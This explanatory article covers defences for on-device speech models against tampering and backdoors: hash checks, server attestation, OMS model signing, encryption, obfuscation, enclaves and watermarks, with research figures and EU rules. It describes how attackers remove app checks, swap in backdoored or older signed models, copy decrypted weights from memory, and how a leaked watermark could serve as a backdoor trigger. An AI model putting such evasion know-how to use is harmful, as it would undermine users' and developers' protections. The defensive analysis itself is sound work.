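An app can hash its model before loading it and compare the result with a stored value. It can also check its own signing certificate and stop if it isn't the developer's. These checks work well against an attacker who can overwrite the model but not the code, such as another app with access to a shared folder.

Hash checks work less well against repackaging, because the attacker is already altering the package that contains the check and can delete the comparison or replace the stored hash with that of their own model. Such checks can still defeat automated tools, as anti-repackaging protection did in 34 of the apps in the *DeepPayload* study, but a patient attacker can study an app and remove its protection by hand.

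MMGuard, a tool that Huang and colleagues describe, ties a model more closely to its app. It rewrites selected layers so that they give correct results only with a key derived partly from the app's signature, so a copied model fails in another app. It also checks the model's hash at startup and stops the app if the file has changed. MMGuard could protect 37 of 43 apps automatically, and it made startup 50% to 69% slower, adding 449 milliseconds on average. A voice app would have this delay when it loads the model, not at every command.

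The phone must still calculate the key and run the checks, so an attacker can watch a genuine copy of the app do both. An attacker with their own backdoored model doesn't need the key, because they can remove MMGuard's code and load their model in the usual way.

### Asking a server to check the app

Attestation moves the decision to a server, where someone who has altered the app can't change it. Suppose a bank's app verifies a customer's voice on the phone and then asks the bank's server to make a transfer. On Android, the app can use Google's Play Integrity service:

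1. The app hashes the details of the transfer and sends the hash with a request for a verdict.
2. Google's software collects evidence about the app and the phone, and Google's servers return an encrypted, signed token.
3. The app passes the token to the bank's server, which checks that it is recent and belongs to this transfer.
4. The bank's server reads the verdicts and decides whether to make the transfer.

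According to Google's *Integrity verdicts*, "PLAY_RECOGNIZED" means the app and its certificate match a version that Google Play distributes. A repackaged copy should get "UNRECOGNIZED_VERSION". Another verdict covers the phone and, on Android 13 or later, can include hardware-backed proof that the phone started a certified version of Android. This verdict is blank if Google finds signs that someone has taken control of the system or is intercepting the app's calls.

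Apple's equivalent is App Attest. The app creates a key tied to the Secure Enclave, which protects cryptographic keys on Apple devices, and Apple vouches for the key. According to Apple's *Validating apps that connect to your server*, the server first sends a random, one-time challenge, which makes it hard for an attacker to reuse an old answer. The app can then sign later requests with the same key. Apple's *Secure your apps with App Attest* (2026) also recommends tracking how many different keys a device has used in about 30 days, because a high number may mean one compromised device is serving many fake apps. Apple says App Attest can't definitively identify a device with a compromised operating system.

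Neither service checks a speech model that arrived after installation. To close this gap, a developer could have the app hash its loaded model and include the hash in its request to the server. If the verdict shows that the app is genuine and the phone is sound, the server has good reason to trust the reported hash and can compare it with the released model's hash.

Attestation also requires a server that can refuse something the app needs. The bank can refuse a transfer, but a repackaged dictation app that works offline can run without a server's approval. Someone who installs such a copy gets no protection from attestation, even if the genuine app uses it.

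Few Android apps seem to use Play Integrity. *AttestLens* (MacDonald and Herwig, 2026) searched 125,421 apps for references to Play Integrity or its predecessor, SafetyNet, and found neither in about 90% of them. The sample included 12,847 banking apps, of which 321 (2.5%) referred to Play Integrity. Another 1,005 referred only to SafetyNet, which Google shut down in January 2025. The share was higher among apps with at least a million downloads, at 9.3%. Some apps in the collection date from 2017, so the figures probably understate use among apps that developers still maintain. But a reference in the code doesn't prove that a server acts on the verdict, and most of the references were only in third-party components.

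### Signing the model itself

A developer can also sign a model separately from the app. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a common format for this from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). The publisher lists all the model's files with a hash for each and signs the list. The signature is a separate file, so the model doesn't change.

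Signing the list protects a speech model better than signing the weights alone, because tampering with the other files can also change how the app behaves. If an attacker swapped "stop" and "off" in the ten-word recogniser's label file, the app would confuse the two commands even though the weights were intact.

The checking tool verifies the signature and then recomputes the file hashes, according to the documentation for *model-signing 1.1.1*. The user also has to know whose signature to expect, since an attacker can sign a model too. The examples in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* therefore require the user to name the expected signer. The Sigstore project lets publishers sign with an online identity without having to manage a long-term key. OMS also supports ordinary keys and company certificates.

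Adoption is still early. IBM's *Signature verification* explains how to check the company's signed models but calls the feature experimental. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, reports that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle are adopting it. The first official tools were a command-line program and a Python library, which suit a developer's computer better than a phone. A developer can use them to check a downloaded checkpoint, but the app will probably need its own code to check an update.

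### One update from signing to loading

Suppose the developer of the ten-word recogniser releases version 8 of the model as a download. The table shows what could get through at each stage of the update's path to the phone if a check were missing.

| Stage | Necessary check | What gets through without it |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The developer signs only the converted files that passed testing | A model that an intruder put on the build machine, now with a genuine signature |
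| Hosting | The developer keeps the signing key off the download server | A model that an intruder on the server has signed |
| Signature | The app uses a public key from its own package | A model signed by an attacker, who supplies a matching key in the same download |
| Files | The app recomputes the hash of every file | An altered label file beside the genuine weights |
| Version | The app rejects anything older than its current model | Version 6, with a valid signature and a backdoor that the developer has since removed |
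| Loading | The app keeps the files in private storage and loads the copy it checked | A file that another app swaps in after the check |

An encrypted connection keeps people on the same Wi-Fi network from altering the download but doesn't stop an intruder on the server from doing so, while a signature protects against both.

Developers can easily overlook the version check because every old model has a valid signature. A list of files and hashes doesn't show which model is newer, so the developer should put the version number in one of the signed files. If any check fails, the app should keep using the last model that passed.

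### What encryption adds

Encryption stops someone who only unpacks the app from reading the model, but not someone who copies the decrypted model from memory. Sun and colleagues recovered models this way even when developers had encrypted them several times or had also encrypted the code that loads them. The extra layers of encryption didn't help because the app had removed them all before the researchers copied the model.

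Encryption is also a poor substitute for a signature. The app usually decrypts the model with the same key the developer used to encrypt it. An attacker who finds this key can encrypt a backdoored model, and the app will decrypt it as if it were genuine. A signature check uses a public key, which is safer to leave in an app because it can verify signatures but can't create them.

### Obfuscation

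Obfuscation makes a model hard to understand but leaves it usable. *ModelObfuscator* describes a tool that gives a model's layers meaningless names and false sizes, and adds fake layers and connections. The tool also moves the weights out of the model file and into the library that runs the model. The modified library ignores the fake parts and does the original calculation, so the results don't change.

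The researchers tested the obfuscation on ten image models, two of them from Android apps. Three conversion tools and a program that reads the model file directly could each extract nine or ten of the original models but none of the obfuscated ones. Another attack, which searches for a similar public model, succeeded on eight of the originals and none of the obfuscated versions. Moving the weights alone reduced the number of matches from eight to two.

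The obfuscated models took about 1% longer to run and used about 20% more memory. Obfuscation also added 3.2 to 59.8 megabytes to the combined size of the model and its library. The ten-word recogniser takes up about one megabyte, so even the smallest increase would be about three times its size. All these measurements come from a workstation, so they don't show the effect on a phone's speed or battery.

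According to the *SoK* survey by Huang and colleagues, later work showed that an attacker who watches the app run can recover information that ModelObfuscator hides. A newer tool, DynaMO, reduced the share of weights that an attacker could extract from 98.76% to 52.52%, but it used 28.1% more memory. An attacker who recovers half the weights may still learn which public checkpoint the developer started from.

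An attacker can sometimes replace a model without reading the original. If they know the expected input and output, they can train a new keyword spotter on public recordings and install it with an ordinary library. Obfuscation means this takes more work, but it doesn't check which model the app loads.

### Enclaves

An enclave lets the app decrypt and run a model in memory that the phone's ordinary software can't read. Bayerl, Frassetto and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Model Guard*, built an early version for keyword spotting on an ARM processor. It works in three stages:

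1. The phone loads the enclave's software and locks it so that the operating system can't change it. A trusted component hashes the software and signs the hash, which lets the developer confirm remotely that the enclave is genuine.
2. The developer encrypts the model with a key made for that enclave and that version of the model. The phone keeps the encrypted file in ordinary storage.
3. The developer sends the key, and the enclave decrypts the model. Audio from the microphone reaches the enclave through a protected route, and the phone no longer needs a network connection.

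The developer can stop a phone from going back to an old model by no longer sending its key.

The researchers tested a 49-kilobyte model on 100 one-second clips of ten words. It recognised 75% of the clips both inside and outside the enclave. The test was meant to check that the enclave didn't reduce accuracy, not to achieve high accuracy. Processing all the clips took 387 milliseconds inside the enclave and 379 outside, a difference of 2%. These times exclude reading from the microphone, which requires switching between the enclave and the protected part of the system. Each switch takes about 0.3 milliseconds.

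The test ran on a development board because most phone makers don't give developers the necessary access to the processor's security features. Six years later, Huang and colleagues report that phones still lack widely adopted software that lets developers run models in enclaves without special work.

Research systems can now protect much larger models. The same survey describes LEAP, which moves models and their code out of existing apps into isolated compartments, and ASGARD, which extends protection to the chips that speed up AI calculations. TZ-LLM runs a whole language model in protected memory. This protection makes the first piece of text take 5.2% to 28.3% longer to appear and slows the rest by 1.3% to 4.9%. These figures may be the best available guide to how much protection would slow a large transcription model, which also writes its output piece by piece, but they weren't measured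 on speech.

Some designs use less protected memory by running disguised weights outside the enclave. An attack called ArrowMatch recovered such weights from language models by comparing them with the public models they came from. A speech app built on Whisper could have the same weakness, because anyone can download the original weights.

An enclave doesn't block a backdoor trigger, because the trigger reaches the model through the microphone like any other sound. It also can't protect people who install a repackaged app that runs a backdoored model outside the enclave. They would have no obvious way to tell the difference, but a server that required attestation could detect it.

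### Why a watermark doesn't prevent tampering

A watermark helps a developer prove that someone has stolen a model. Huang and colleagues' tool, *THEMIS*, adds one to a finished app by changing a few of the model's weights so that certain secret inputs produce chosen outputs. If a competitor's app produces the same outputs from those inputs, its model is probably a copy. The researchers intended the tool for app stores, which would keep a database of the secret inputs. It worked on 327 of 403 apps from Google Play (81.14%). The detailed tests used image models.

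A watermark provides evidence of ownership only after a model has been stolen, and it doesn't stop an app from loading a different model. Someone could also plant a backdoor in a watermarked model without removing the watermark, and the model would still pass a watermark check.

The watermark is a kind of backdoor, and *THEMIS* uses backdoor algorithms to create it. In a speech app, the secret input might be a sound that makes the recogniser output "off". Anyone who stole the store's database would then have a working trigger for every app in it. An auditor searching for backdoors might also find the watermark and be unable to tell whether it was malicious. These risks seem hard to justify for a model that controls payments or locks. The watermark can also reduce accuracy, by up to 12.76% when the model's labels are missing, according to the *SoK* survey.

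### What secrecy costs auditors

Encrypting a model can keep even the app's own developer from inspecting it. Sun and colleagues describe companies that license ready-made kits for tasks such as voice recognition, which app developers use without seeing inside. If the kit's model is encrypted, the developer can't search it for a backdoor, and an outside auditor would have to break the encryption first.

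The supplier could publish the model's hash, but this is useful only if somebody has examined the file. The supplier could give an auditor the readable model, under a confidentiality agreement, along with the encrypted file that goes into the app. The auditor would confirm that the encrypted file decrypts to the readable model, test the readable model and publish the hash of the encrypted file. Anyone could then check that their copy of the app contains the file the auditor examined. Every update would need a new hash and at least a shorter round of tests.

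This arrangement would meet most commercial needs for secrecy, but the supplier would choose the auditor and decide how much to disclose, including whether to share the training data.

Offline Model Guard encrypts the model differently for each phone, so no single published hash would match every encrypted copy. This makes it harder for outsiders to check that everyone receives the same model. Its attestation covers the enclave's software but not the model, which arrives later, so a developer could send one person a different model without outsiders noticing. If the enclave also reported the hash of the decrypted model, outsiders could detect the swap without seeing the weights.

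### Duties for third-party models

The signing rules for Android and iPhones establish who signed an app but not whether a model inside it is safe. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, goes further by requiring makers of software products to take due care that third-party components don't compromise security. As adopted, its main duties apply from December 2027. A downloaded speech checkpoint would probably count as a component, but the act doesn't prescribe a test for backdoors.

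The EU's AI Act addresses such attacks more directly, requiring high-risk systems to have measures, where appropriate, against poisoned training data and tampered pre-trained components. The act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use. The biometric part of that list excludes systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, so the rules may not cover a bank app's voice check.
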